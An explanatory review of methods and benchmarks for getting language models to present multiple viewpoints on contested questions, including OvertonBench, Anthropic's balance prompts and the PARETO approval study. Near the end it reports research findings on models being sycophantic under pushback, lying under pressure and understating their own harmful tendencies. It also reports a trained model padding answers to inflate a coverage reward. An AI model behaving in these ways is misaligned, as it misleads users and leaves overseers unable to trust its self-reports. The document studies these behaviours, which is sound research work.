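# Prompting and decoding methods for surfacing alternative viewpoints in language model responses, and their limits

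## What does it mean for a model to surface alternative viewpoints, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Some requests raise questions of value, on which informed people disagree even when they agree on the facts, such as whether a country should abolish the death penalty, how far it should restrict guns, or what matters most in a marriage. A model surfaces alternative viewpoints when its replies to such a question set out more than one position that people hold. Developers can train a model to do this. People who cannot retrain it can use cheaper methods, such as changing its instructions, asking it for several answers at once, or changing the procedure that picks its words.

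Asked "Should governments abolish the death penalty?", a model might give a one-sided reply: "Yes. Courts convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution." A two-sided reply would give that argument, add that supporters of the penalty think some murders deserve death, and leave the decision to the reader. If five people each asked the same model in a fresh conversation, four might get the wrongful-conviction argument in slightly different words, and the fifth might read that abolition would save the cost of long appeals. Those five replies would contain two arguments, both for abolition. None of the seven hypothetical replies includes the view that the penalty should be kept for terrorism alone, or that it is wrong because only God may take a life.

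People's actual opinions are at least this varied. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted American participants by their opinions on the death penalty and found nine groups.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After "Governments should", for example, a model might give "abolish" a probability of 0.6, "keep" 0.3 and "restrict" 0.1, though a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens. Decoding turns these probabilities into text by picking a token, adding it to the end, and running the model again on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, which is why the same question can get different replies. It also affects what follows, since a sentence that continues with "abolish" will normally go on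 to argue for abolition.

Temperature is a decoding setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and less even when lowered. Decoding at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2 the three numbers above become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, for example, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) ran every model in their comparison at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.9. Under those settings "abolish" and "keep" together account for about 0.95, so "restrict" is excluded and the reply can't take the middle position at that point.

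The model's probabilities come from two stages of training. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may continue a question with an answer, a joke or more questions. The second, post-training, often uses ratings from people or other models. It turns the base model into an assistant and tends to narrow the range of answers.

Both stages are over by the time a user types a question, but the text the model reads and the way it generates its reply can still be changed. The operator of a service can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation with every request. The user can reword the question or ask for several answers in one reply. Whoever runs the model can alter the decoding, or draw many samples and merge them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70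 works, points out that changes to the model's input leave its parameters (the numbers set by training) untouched. This makes such changes easy to apply and reverse. It also makes them easy to overrate, because a model can visibly respond to an instruction without giving an answer that matches what anyone thinks.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can verify conclusively, or that an overwhelming majority across different backgrounds would accept. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it refers to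 the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

On this basis they define three properties. A response is Overton pluralistic if it sets out the whole window. A model is steerably pluralistic if it answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a school of ethics or a particular community's outlook. It is distributionally pluralistic if, over many samples, it gives each answer as often as a named population does.

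Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a hypothetical question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change. An Overton-pluralistic response presents all three positions. One might test steerability by telling the model to put people with limited mobility first and checking whether its answer follows that priority coherently. Over 100 samples, a distributionally pluralistic model would favour broad expansion about 50 times, expansion with exemptions about 30 times, and no change about 20 times.

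Each property has drawbacks. Under distributional pluralism, a position with 2 per cent support appears in one reply out of fifty, so a person who asks once will probably miss it. Someone must also choose the population to match, and a model can match that population overall while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities gets both groups badly wrong but still reproduces the overall share of 0.5. With steerability, broad labels reduce people to stereotypes, as Sorensen and colleagues note, and a reader who does not know which perspectives to request gets little help. Overton pluralism does not require the reader to know the perspectives in advance, but someone has to decide which ones count as reasonable, and a poor decision gives weak positions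 the same standing as strong ones.

Overton pluralism comes closest to what people usually mean by surfacing alternative viewpoints, but it is the least studied of the three kinds of pluralism. When Wu and Bodhwani sorted published work into the three kinds, they made 38 assignments, and only four were to Overton pluralism.

### Coverage, variety and symmetry

Studies of balance measure several different things under similar names. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that a single response represents. Variety is how much the responses differ when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. Symmetry, or even-handedness, is how similarly a model treats opposing requests. Developers test it with paired prompts, such as one for a speech in favour of abolition and one for a speech against it, and compare the speeches' depth and quality and the model's willingness to write them.

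A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that returns the same paragraph on the death penalty every time, with six positions in it, has high coverage but no variety. Another might argue a single position in each reply and a different one on each run, which gives plenty of variety but shows each reader only one position. A model could also treat the sides symmetrically when asked for speeches, writing equally good ones for both, and still reply "abolish it" to everyone who asks whether the death penalty should be kept.

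Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, argue for a similar separation between a model's central position, the span of its outputs and its coverage of both sides. Their scheme organises existing measures, so it does not show how often the three diverge in practice. The conceptual case for separating them seems strong enough without that evidence. Variety in particular is a poor measure of coverage, because replies can differ from one another and still omit views that people hold, or include views that nobody holds.

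Coverage can also be measured across a set of responses, which makes it much easier to achieve. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews by models and counted a topic as covered if it appeared at least once in the generated set. Gemini 2.5, when told to write as various personas, covered 98 per cent of the topics in the human reviews. It also came closest to the proportions in which people discussed them, so breadth and distributional match can occur together. But a person who reads only one of the generated reviews may see very few of those topics.

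### Coverage and validity

A response can raise its coverage by listing more positions, including ones that nobody holds. For this reason Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints a model presents that people actually hold:

Coverage = matching positions ÷ positions that people hold

Validity = matching positions ÷ positions that the model lists

Suppose people hold eight positions on the death penalty, and a model lists six, four of which match. Coverage is 4/8, or 0.50, and validity is 4/6, or 0.67. The two that don't match might be a position no one holds and a rewording of one already on the list. A model that lists twenty positions and matches seven has a coverage of 0.88 and a validity of 0.35. A model that lists only one popular position has a coverage of 0.13 and a validity of 1.00.

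Fu and colleagues trained a small model with one reward for coverage and another for distinct perspectives. When they left out the second reward, the model's responses kept getting longer. They interpret this as the model padding its responses to increase coverage without adding new views.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, show the trade-off across many samples. They tested five open models on creative tasks, one of which asks for unusual uses of common objects, and mapped every answer into a space where similar answers lie close together. The share of human answers with a model answer nearby corresponds closely to coverage, and the share of model answers with a human answer nearby corresponds closely to validity. On the object task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered validity from 0.97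 to 0.92. A new, equally large sample of people had a coverage of 0.89 and a validity of 0.90. People therefore gave answers outside the recorded human range slightly more often than the models did, so a validity close to 1 may partly reflect a model giving obvious answers. The models were small and the tasks apolitical, so these results do not necessarily carry over to moral or political disagreement.

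Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on validity for policy questions. In *DOCKET*, they assembled 42.3 million public comments on regulations proposed by United States agencies, then gave models a proposed rule and asked how it should change. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched comments people had submitted, though the test is strict, since a sensible objection that nobody filed counts as a miss. The breakdown by group is perhaps more informative, as most of the models agreed most with government commenters, matching up to 68 per cent of their claims, and least with labor unions, matching as few as 26 per cent.

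A single coverage score would not show that difference. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes existing studies of Overton pluralism in general for reporting how much of the window a model covers without discussing which topics it leaves out. A coverage of 0.50 could mean that a model omits four eccentric positions or the four that most people hold.

Coverage also depends on where the list of human positions comes from. Merging two of the eight positions in the example above changes the coverage, even though the response stays the same. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes free-form answers from crowd discussions, breaks them into separate claims, and checks how many a model covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people directly.

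### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants in the United States, who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and were also representative by political party. Of the study's 60 questions, 15 were politically charged, on topics such as tariffs, gun control and the death penalty, and 45 concerned values more broadly, on topics such as religion and relationships. Each participant received three questions at random. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how far responses from eight models represented their perspective, and then voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. The study collected 28,992 ratings of model responses.

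A clustering algorithm adapted from the online deliberation system Polis identifies the viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. The researchers therefore did not have to list positions in advance or trust a language model to do so. Participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it, which suggests that the groups are real but not sharply separated.

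A response represents a group if the members' average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). Coverage is the fraction of groups that a response represents, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each group by its size. On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. A response that represented the supporters of stricter laws (61 per cent) and one mixed group (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them. Neither version measures validity, so a response loses no points for including a position that no participant holds.

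The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1.0 would mean that every group felt represented on every question. A response that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a group as represented if any of the eight models satisfied it raises the score to only 0.69. The differences between models are small, and only Gemma 3-27B, the lowest scorer, differed significantly from the average. The ranking depends heavily on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model on the political questions and significantly below average on the others, while DeepSeek V3 was worst on the political questions and best on the rest.

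The death penalty question shows why both versions of the score are necessary. DeepSeek R1 represented four of the nine groups, a coverage of 0.44, but those four contained less than 7 per cent of the participants, or roughly one person per group, since about sixty people answered each question. GPT-4.1 represented only three groups, but they contained 41 per cent of the participants. The unweighted score, questionably, treats one person's voting pattern as a viewpoint equal to that of twenty people. The models also perform poorly on the weighted score. Over all 60 questions, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than 0.52, which is what a response would have scored by satisfying only the largest group each time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

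OvertonBench is also limited by its American sample, since a position that is common elsewhere but rare in the United States may not form a group.

#### The automated judge

Collecting human ratings for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' responses. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other responses, then predicted how they would rate a given response. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so the judge was only slightly better at predicting individual people's ratings.

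For whole models the reported agreement is much better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between judge and human scores (1 would mean an identical order). But this figure was calculated by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time, while the other seven models kept their human scores. Ranking all eight models by the judge scores printed in the paper gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and the participants seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter before a human study, and these results seem to support no more than that. A small difference between two judge scores, whether for two models or two prompts, is weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

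#### Neutrality, and a dispute about the scoring

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more politically slanted (r = −0.41). They compared their coverage scores with scores from an earlier study, Model Slant, in which people had judged which party's side a response favoured. The comparison rests on seven models and 15 questions, and a correlation of that size among seven points could easily be chance. Their explanation is still plausible. A bland centrist answer can look neutral while omitting most of what people think, and a response that states several positions firmly may strike a reader as biased towards one of them.

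Fu and colleagues object to how the benchmark's judge defines representation. The judge is prompted to assess whether a single user would feel that the response as a whole represents their view. They argue that under this definition, a response that takes one stance often beats a response that lays out several, because a person who shares that stance finds nothing in it to disagree with. If so, the judge penalises presenting several views, which is what Overton pluralism is supposed to mean. Under their modified prompt, the judge instead assesses whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's opinion, and gives the higher ratings only if the match is prominent enough.

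They have a stake in this because they train models by reinforcement learning to write responses of this kind. But the objection has merit, and it may well apply to the human ratings too. Participants rated how far a response represented their perspective, and a firm opponent of the death penalty could reasonably give a 3 to a fair summary that spends half its length on the case for it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the question of what drives such ratings to future work.

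A weakness of the modified prompt is that a reader can find their view stated in a response and still think it was poorly represented. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have changed what the benchmark measures and present their version as an adjusted setting. In that setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 when instructed to write from multiple perspectives. This score is not evidence of progress over the 0.35 to 0.41 in the human study, because the judge looked for matching views, whereas the human scores are based on whether people felt represented.

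## What changes when a system prompt asks for balance?

Developers who want a chatbot to be balanced on politics often put the request in its system prompt, because the instruction then applies to every conversation and needs no training. Asking for balance can mean telling the model to withhold its opinions, use neutral terms, present more than one side, or make the best case for a view when a user asks for it.

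Suppose a model without any of these instructions answers "Should governments abolish the death penalty?" with "Yes. State killing is barbaric, and courts sometimes condemn innocent people." If the developer tells it to withhold opinions, it might reply, "Critics call the death penalty barbaric and point out that courts sometimes condemn innocent people." This removes the verdict, but both arguments still favour abolition. An instruction to use neutral terms might produce "Yes. Execution is wrong, and courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death", which keeps the verdict but drops the loaded words. Only an instruction to present several sides would add the argument that some murders deserve death, and the model could still recommend abolition.

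An instruction to make the best case for a view on request would not change the answer to this question. It matters when a user asks for something like a speech in favour of executions. A model that follows the instruction writes a speech that supporters of the death penalty would be happy to give, where it might otherwise have refused or written a feeble one. This makes the model more even-handed across requests, but it doesn't add a second viewpoint to any single reply.

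These instructions correspond to faults that developers find in their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that when the company's models show political bias, they most often express personal opinions, cover the sides unequally or respond to a heated user with charged language.

### Anthropic's instructions

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude.ai website and mobile apps. Its November 2025 post, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, lists six behaviours that the company had just added to the prompt. Claude "should avoid giving users unsolicited political opinions", be factually accurate on any topic, and engage respectfully with a range of views, without unsolicited judgement or persuasion. It should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded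 terminology where possible". If a user asks, it should also give the best case for most viewpoints, well enough to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

Most of these instructions apply only under a condition that the model has to interpret. A user who asks Claude outright what it thinks of the death penalty has solicited an opinion, so the rule against unsolicited opinions does not determine how Claude should reply. The instruction to represent multiple perspectives applies only where there is no consensus, and Claude has to judge whether there is one.

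A year later the wording was longer and more specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that prints the prompt in English, includes a version from 9 November 2026. Under it, Claude treats a request to argue for a position as a request for "the best case its defenders would make", and declines only if the position is very extreme, such as support for endangering children. It presents the case as one others would make and ends with opposing perspectives or factual disputes, even when it agrees with the position. On contested political topics, it can keep its opinion to itself and give an overview of existing positions. It can also turn down a request for a one-word answer. This version has no equivalent of the earlier line about neutral terminology, though Claude may still prefer neutral terms because of its training.

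These prompts have covered help with arguing a view since at least July 2024, when the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included tasks involving "the expression of views held by a significant number of people" (Willison, 2024). The rule about ending with the other side is more useful to a reader who wants to see alternatives, because the speech in favour of executions would then close with at least some of the case for abolition.

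The 2026 prompt also has rules about politicians, some of which remove viewpoints from an answer. If a user asks who a candidate is or where they stand, Claude describes the candidate's background, positions and record, and leaves out critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user asks for them. If the user asks for a critique or a defence, Claude provides it in full, then gives the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), which prints a prompt from 1 September, has the general rules on even-handedness but not the ones about politicians. The rules about politicians are meant to make Claude treat every politician with the same willingness, effort and tone. Leaving out criticism of all candidates achieves this, but someone who asks only where a candidate stands on the death penalty will not learn why anyone objects.

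Another company's product may run Claude without any of this wording. Anthropic notes that businesses with direct access to the model don't have to follow these standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own values.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt evaluation

Anthropic published an automated test of even-handedness alongside the list of behaviours, with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as a pair on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out at one pair for each combination. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

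Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests received helpful responses with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second, opposing perspectives, is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, either with caveats such as "however" and "although" or by stating the opposing view. The third is how often the model refused.

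Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of its responses, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (35), Grok 4 (34) and Llama 4 (31). Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9 per cent.

Sonnet 4.5 therefore treated opposing requests almost equally well, yet about two thirds of its responses did not acknowledge the other side. This may not be a fault, since many requests were for persuasive writing, but it shows that symmetry without coverage occurs in practice.

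The scores are very weak evidence about the effect of system prompts. Both Claude models ran with Anthropic's latest prompt, Grok 4 and Llama 4 ran with their own developers' prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. The model with the highest score had no system prompt and the model with the lowest had one. This doesn't show that system prompts make models less even-handed, because the models also differ in their training, in how much they reason before answering, and in what their prompts contain.

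Isolating a prompt's effect requires running the same model on the same requests with and without the prompt. Anthropic writes that the system prompt "can make a substantial difference" to Claude's responses but gives no figure, though the prompt was later tested on Claude Opus 4.7. The size of the difference matters because Claude's training also encourages balance. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models during training for traits such as discussing political topics without taking sides. In an update on its election safeguards, the company describes the system prompt as reinforcing this training. Without the prompt, Claude might still have scored about 94 per cent, or far less.

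In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that AI companies should not grade their own models for bias, because a model may fail to detect a slant it shares and the public is unlikely to trust the result. Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against a competitor's model, GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 per cent of the even-handedness judgements. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85 per cent. The models' agreement shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but both could still judge slant differently from most readers.

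The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where the graders disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response only said that the issue is complex and that people see it differently, without doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4. This disagreement is a concern for anyone testing a balance instruction this way, because telling a model to be neutral may well produce more of these empty replies, and a lenient grader would count them as successes.

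### Neutral prompts and perceived slant

Hall's alternative is to ask the public. With the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, he ran the Model Slant study, whose scores Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared with their own. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked them to compare the answers' political slant. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, but Republicans saw it as stronger.

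Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Readers perceived less left-leaning slant, and this change was particularly clear among Republicans. Readers also rated the answers higher in quality and were more inclined to trust them. Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models in future.

Asking for balance clearly reduces perceived slant, but the practical size of the reduction is less certain. Polarization Research Lab calls it significant, though with this many evaluations even a small change would be statistically significant, and much of the slant could remain. Republicans' interest rose only modestly, which is a reason not to expect a large effect.

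With the instruction, the models were more likely to use words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and phrases such as "careful consideration", which may help explain why it worked. Harrison quotes two answers on the death penalty that readers perceived quite differently. A model from Alibaba recommended abolition because it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers found this left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides. The two answers come from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but the Google model's answer shows what a good neutral answer can contain. A worse answer might add careful phrases to the same one-sided arguments, and readers could rate either kind as less slanted.

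In a later round of the study, in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality than those they considered slanted. Hall takes this as evidence that people do not want a model that echoes their politics. He may be right, but the finding is a correlation between two judgements, and readers who like an answer may be more likely to call it unslanted. Hall also accepts that an answer can seem neutral without being accurate, which is how false balance arises.

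### Maximum equal approval

Low slant is an incomplete goal, because a refusal to discuss the death penalty might strike readers as perfectly unslanted and still help none of them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding goal. It defines a neutral response as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and to the same degree.

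For a given question, let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval a response receives from each of the two sides. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The response with *maximum equal approval* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|.

In theory, if the frontier is continuous and runs from responses that one side prefers to responses that the other prefers, it has exactly one point of equal approval (s₁ = s₂), because moving along it always raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. In practice, nobody can test every possible response, so the researchers look for the best of the ones they have, which may fall well short of what a better writer could achieve.

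#### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues applied the definition to 20 contested issues in United States politics and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. For each issue, they chose one survey question to define the sides, such as whether a person favours or opposes the death penalty for people convicted of murder. They took ten questions per issue from Reddit, almost all of them lightly edited real posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. With eight responses to each question, the total was 1,600.

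Five of the eight responses were default answers from different models, with minimal prompting. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three under instructions, one from each side's perspective and one balanced. The balanced response had to contain one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a concluding sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. This requirement is much more specific than telling a model to be neutral because it fixes the layout of the answer, so a model cannot comply merely by adding cautious words.

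The study's 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one randomly chosen response on each, without knowing which model had written it or under what instruction. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so a score of 0.68 indicates mild approval, not that 68 per cent of people approved. The table gives Stray and colleagues' averages over all 20 issues and how often each response came closest to maximum equal approval.

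| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the maximum equal approval response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
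| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

In Grok's row, the default and balanced answers both had a gap of 0.01 between the sides, but both sides liked the default answers less. A measure of slant alone would have ranked the two about equally, which is why the definition needs the Pareto frontier.

The fairest test of the instruction is to compare GPT-5.4's default answer with its balanced one. The instruction raised approval on the conservative side from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it on the liberal side from 0.72 to 0.69, which narrowed the gap from 0.12 to 0.01. Approval rose more on the conservative side than it fell on the liberal side, so the instruction did more than shift approval from one side to the other. Stray and colleagues put the average difference between the sides across issues at under 5 per cent for balanced responses. Only GPT-5.4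 wrote balanced responses, so we can't tell from the study whether the same instruction would help the other models as much.

Default answers from every model except Grok leaned liberal, in line with the Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. But on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most default answers were more popular with conservatives.

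#### The cost of hearing the other side

In PARETO, partisan readers preferred answers that took their side, but only slightly. Approval among conservatives was 0.74 for those answers and 0.68 for balanced ones, and among liberals it was 0.75 and 0.69, so balanced answers scored about 8 per cent lower with each group. When participants rated whether the response was fair, balanced answers scored at most 2 per cent lower on average.

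These figures are also relevant to Fu and colleagues' objection that OvertonBench's judge favours responses with a single stance. Human readers in PARETO also preferred such responses when they shared the stance, but the preference was small on most issues and large on a few. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer gave both sides, and on moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, since every balanced response gave each side one paragraph.

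Participants nevertheless gave balanced responses a very low average rating in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for default answers and 14 per cent for one-sided ones. Some who disliked the balanced responses complained of false balance, including one who insisted that school vouchers do not have two sides. Participants also approved less of answers to politically or emotionally charged questions, especially default answers. A balance instruction may therefore help less when the user is angry than when the question is calmly worded.

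### Coverage and symmetry

Model Slant and PARETO give good evidence that American readers perceive less slant, and on the whole approve more, when a developer asks a model for balance. Neither study measured coverage. PARETO's balanced responses contain two perspectives because the researchers defined each issue by two answers to a survey question and so asked for two paragraphs. In OvertonBench, participants formed nine groups on the death penalty. Someone who would keep the penalty only for terrorism could read a paragraph on each side, approve of the answer as fair, and still not find their own position in it.

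Stray and colleagues accept that many issues have more than two sides. They suggest choosing the sides with an algorithm that guarantees representation to every sufficiently large group of like-minded people. If an answer has room for four positions and the population is 1,000 people, any like-minded group of at least 250 would be guaranteed one of the four. This is a sensible rule for keeping answers short, but it would leave out most of the small groups that OvertonBench counts.

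They also defend the omissions on the grounds that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that long answers are harder to read. By contrast, they say, the OvertonScore always improves as a response includes more perspectives. That isn't quite right, because the score depends on how well represented people feel, and a reader who dislikes an addition may lower their rating. But the two goals do differ, since coverage rewards an answer for representing nine groups, while maximum equal approval may favour an answer that represents two of them briefly and well.

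There is less evidence on symmetry. Both reader studies are mainly about answers to questions, and a model that gives two fair paragraphs on whether to abolish the death penalty might still write a better speech for abolition than against it. Anthropic's paired requests would detect this difference, but its November 2025 post gives no scores without the system prompt for comparison. One encouraging result in PARETO is that GPT-5.4's one-sided answers scored almost equally with the side they favored, at 0.74 among conservatives and 0.75 among liberals. This suggests the model argued about equally well for either side when told to, at least in the view of Americans who already agreed.

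## Can a model tell readers where its answer is partial?

A developer who can't remove the slant from an answer can still try partiality marking, which means having the model tell the reader that a statement is an opinion, whose view it is, or what the answer leaves out. A reader who knows that an answer gives only the case for abolishing the death penalty can look for the case against abolition elsewhere.

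### Forms of marking

Suppose a model answers "Should governments abolish the death penalty?" with "Yes, because courts convict innocent people." The table lists five ways to mark that answer and the condition under which each mark would be accurate.

| Form | Example | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion label | "This is a value judgement: governments should abolish the death penalty." | The sentence expresses a judgement and not a fact |
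| Attribution | "Opponents of the death penalty want it abolished because courts convict innocent people." | Those people hold that view for that reason |
| Stated lean | "My answers on this subject tend to favour abolition." | The model's answers favour abolition across many prompts |
| Note of omission | "I have left out the argument that some murders deserve death." | The argument is missing, and so is nothing else of similar importance |
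| Stated confidence | "I am about 70 per cent sure that executions do not deter murder." | About 70 per cent of the claims the model makes at that level are true |

A reader can check an opinion label by reading the sentence. Attribution is harder to check, and it can hide a slant, because an answer might attribute every argument correctly but take them all from one side. Even so, OpenAI's test for political bias favours attribution over labelling, because it penalises OpenAI's models for presenting political opinions as their own.

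Marking an answer as partial differs from hedging, which only weakens the wording. The hedge "Governments should perhaps consider abolition, though the issue is complex" sounds more cautious than the original answer, but the reader still doesn't learn which arguments are missing or why the answer favours abolition. Marking supplies that information and can leave the recommendation as firm as before. Studies don't always separate the two. For instance, Anthropic's count of responses that acknowledge opposing views includes both.

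Stated confidence is more informative than a hedge, but it is about whether a claim is true, not which claims the answer includes. A model could correctly state with 99 per cent confidence that courts have convicted innocent people and still give a one-sided answer.

### What an accurate mark requires

A statement such as "my answers lean left" needs a point of comparison. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on bills from the United States Congress and answer questions from a national voter survey. On the main partisan dimension, the models fell between the two parties in Congress. Among voters they were much closer to the Democrats, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. These results would therefore support the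 same model describing itself as moderate compared with Congress or left-leaning compared with voters.

A model's political lean also varies by topic. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a model's modest overall preference usually hides strong views that offset one another, some more liberal than those of strong Democrats and others more conservative than those of strong Republicans. A single label for the whole model would therefore mislead readers on some topics. The models gave these answers while role-playing as voters or legislators, so their ordinary answers may differ, but labels would still need to be topic-specific.

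A model can tell readers which views its answer omits only if it can identify those views. This is easiest for familiar arguments the model left out for brevity and much harder for views it rarely produces, which are the ones readers most need to hear about.

### Models' reports of their own bias

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used twelve model configurations from six labs and nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates. Accurate predictions would be higher for the subjects in which the model gave way more often.

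When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04 between predicted and measured rates (1 would be a perfect match). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect how AI assistants behave in general and contain little information about how each model differs from the others.

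Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviours when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result for demographic bias is the most relevant to partiality. Models differed considerably on this evaluation, so accurate self-reports would have differed too. But the correlation was −0.11 when models were given a description and 0.26 when they were given the exact questions, the same as for the question about AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at reporting their own behaviour, though the study could not rule out a small improvement.

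None of the nine evaluations measured political slant, and predicting a tendency is a different task from checking an existing answer. A model that rereads its answer on the death penalty can probably notice an unattributed opinion, but slant in the choice of arguments is harder to notice. Hall's objection to self-grading also applies here.

#### Why a fluent disclosure can be false

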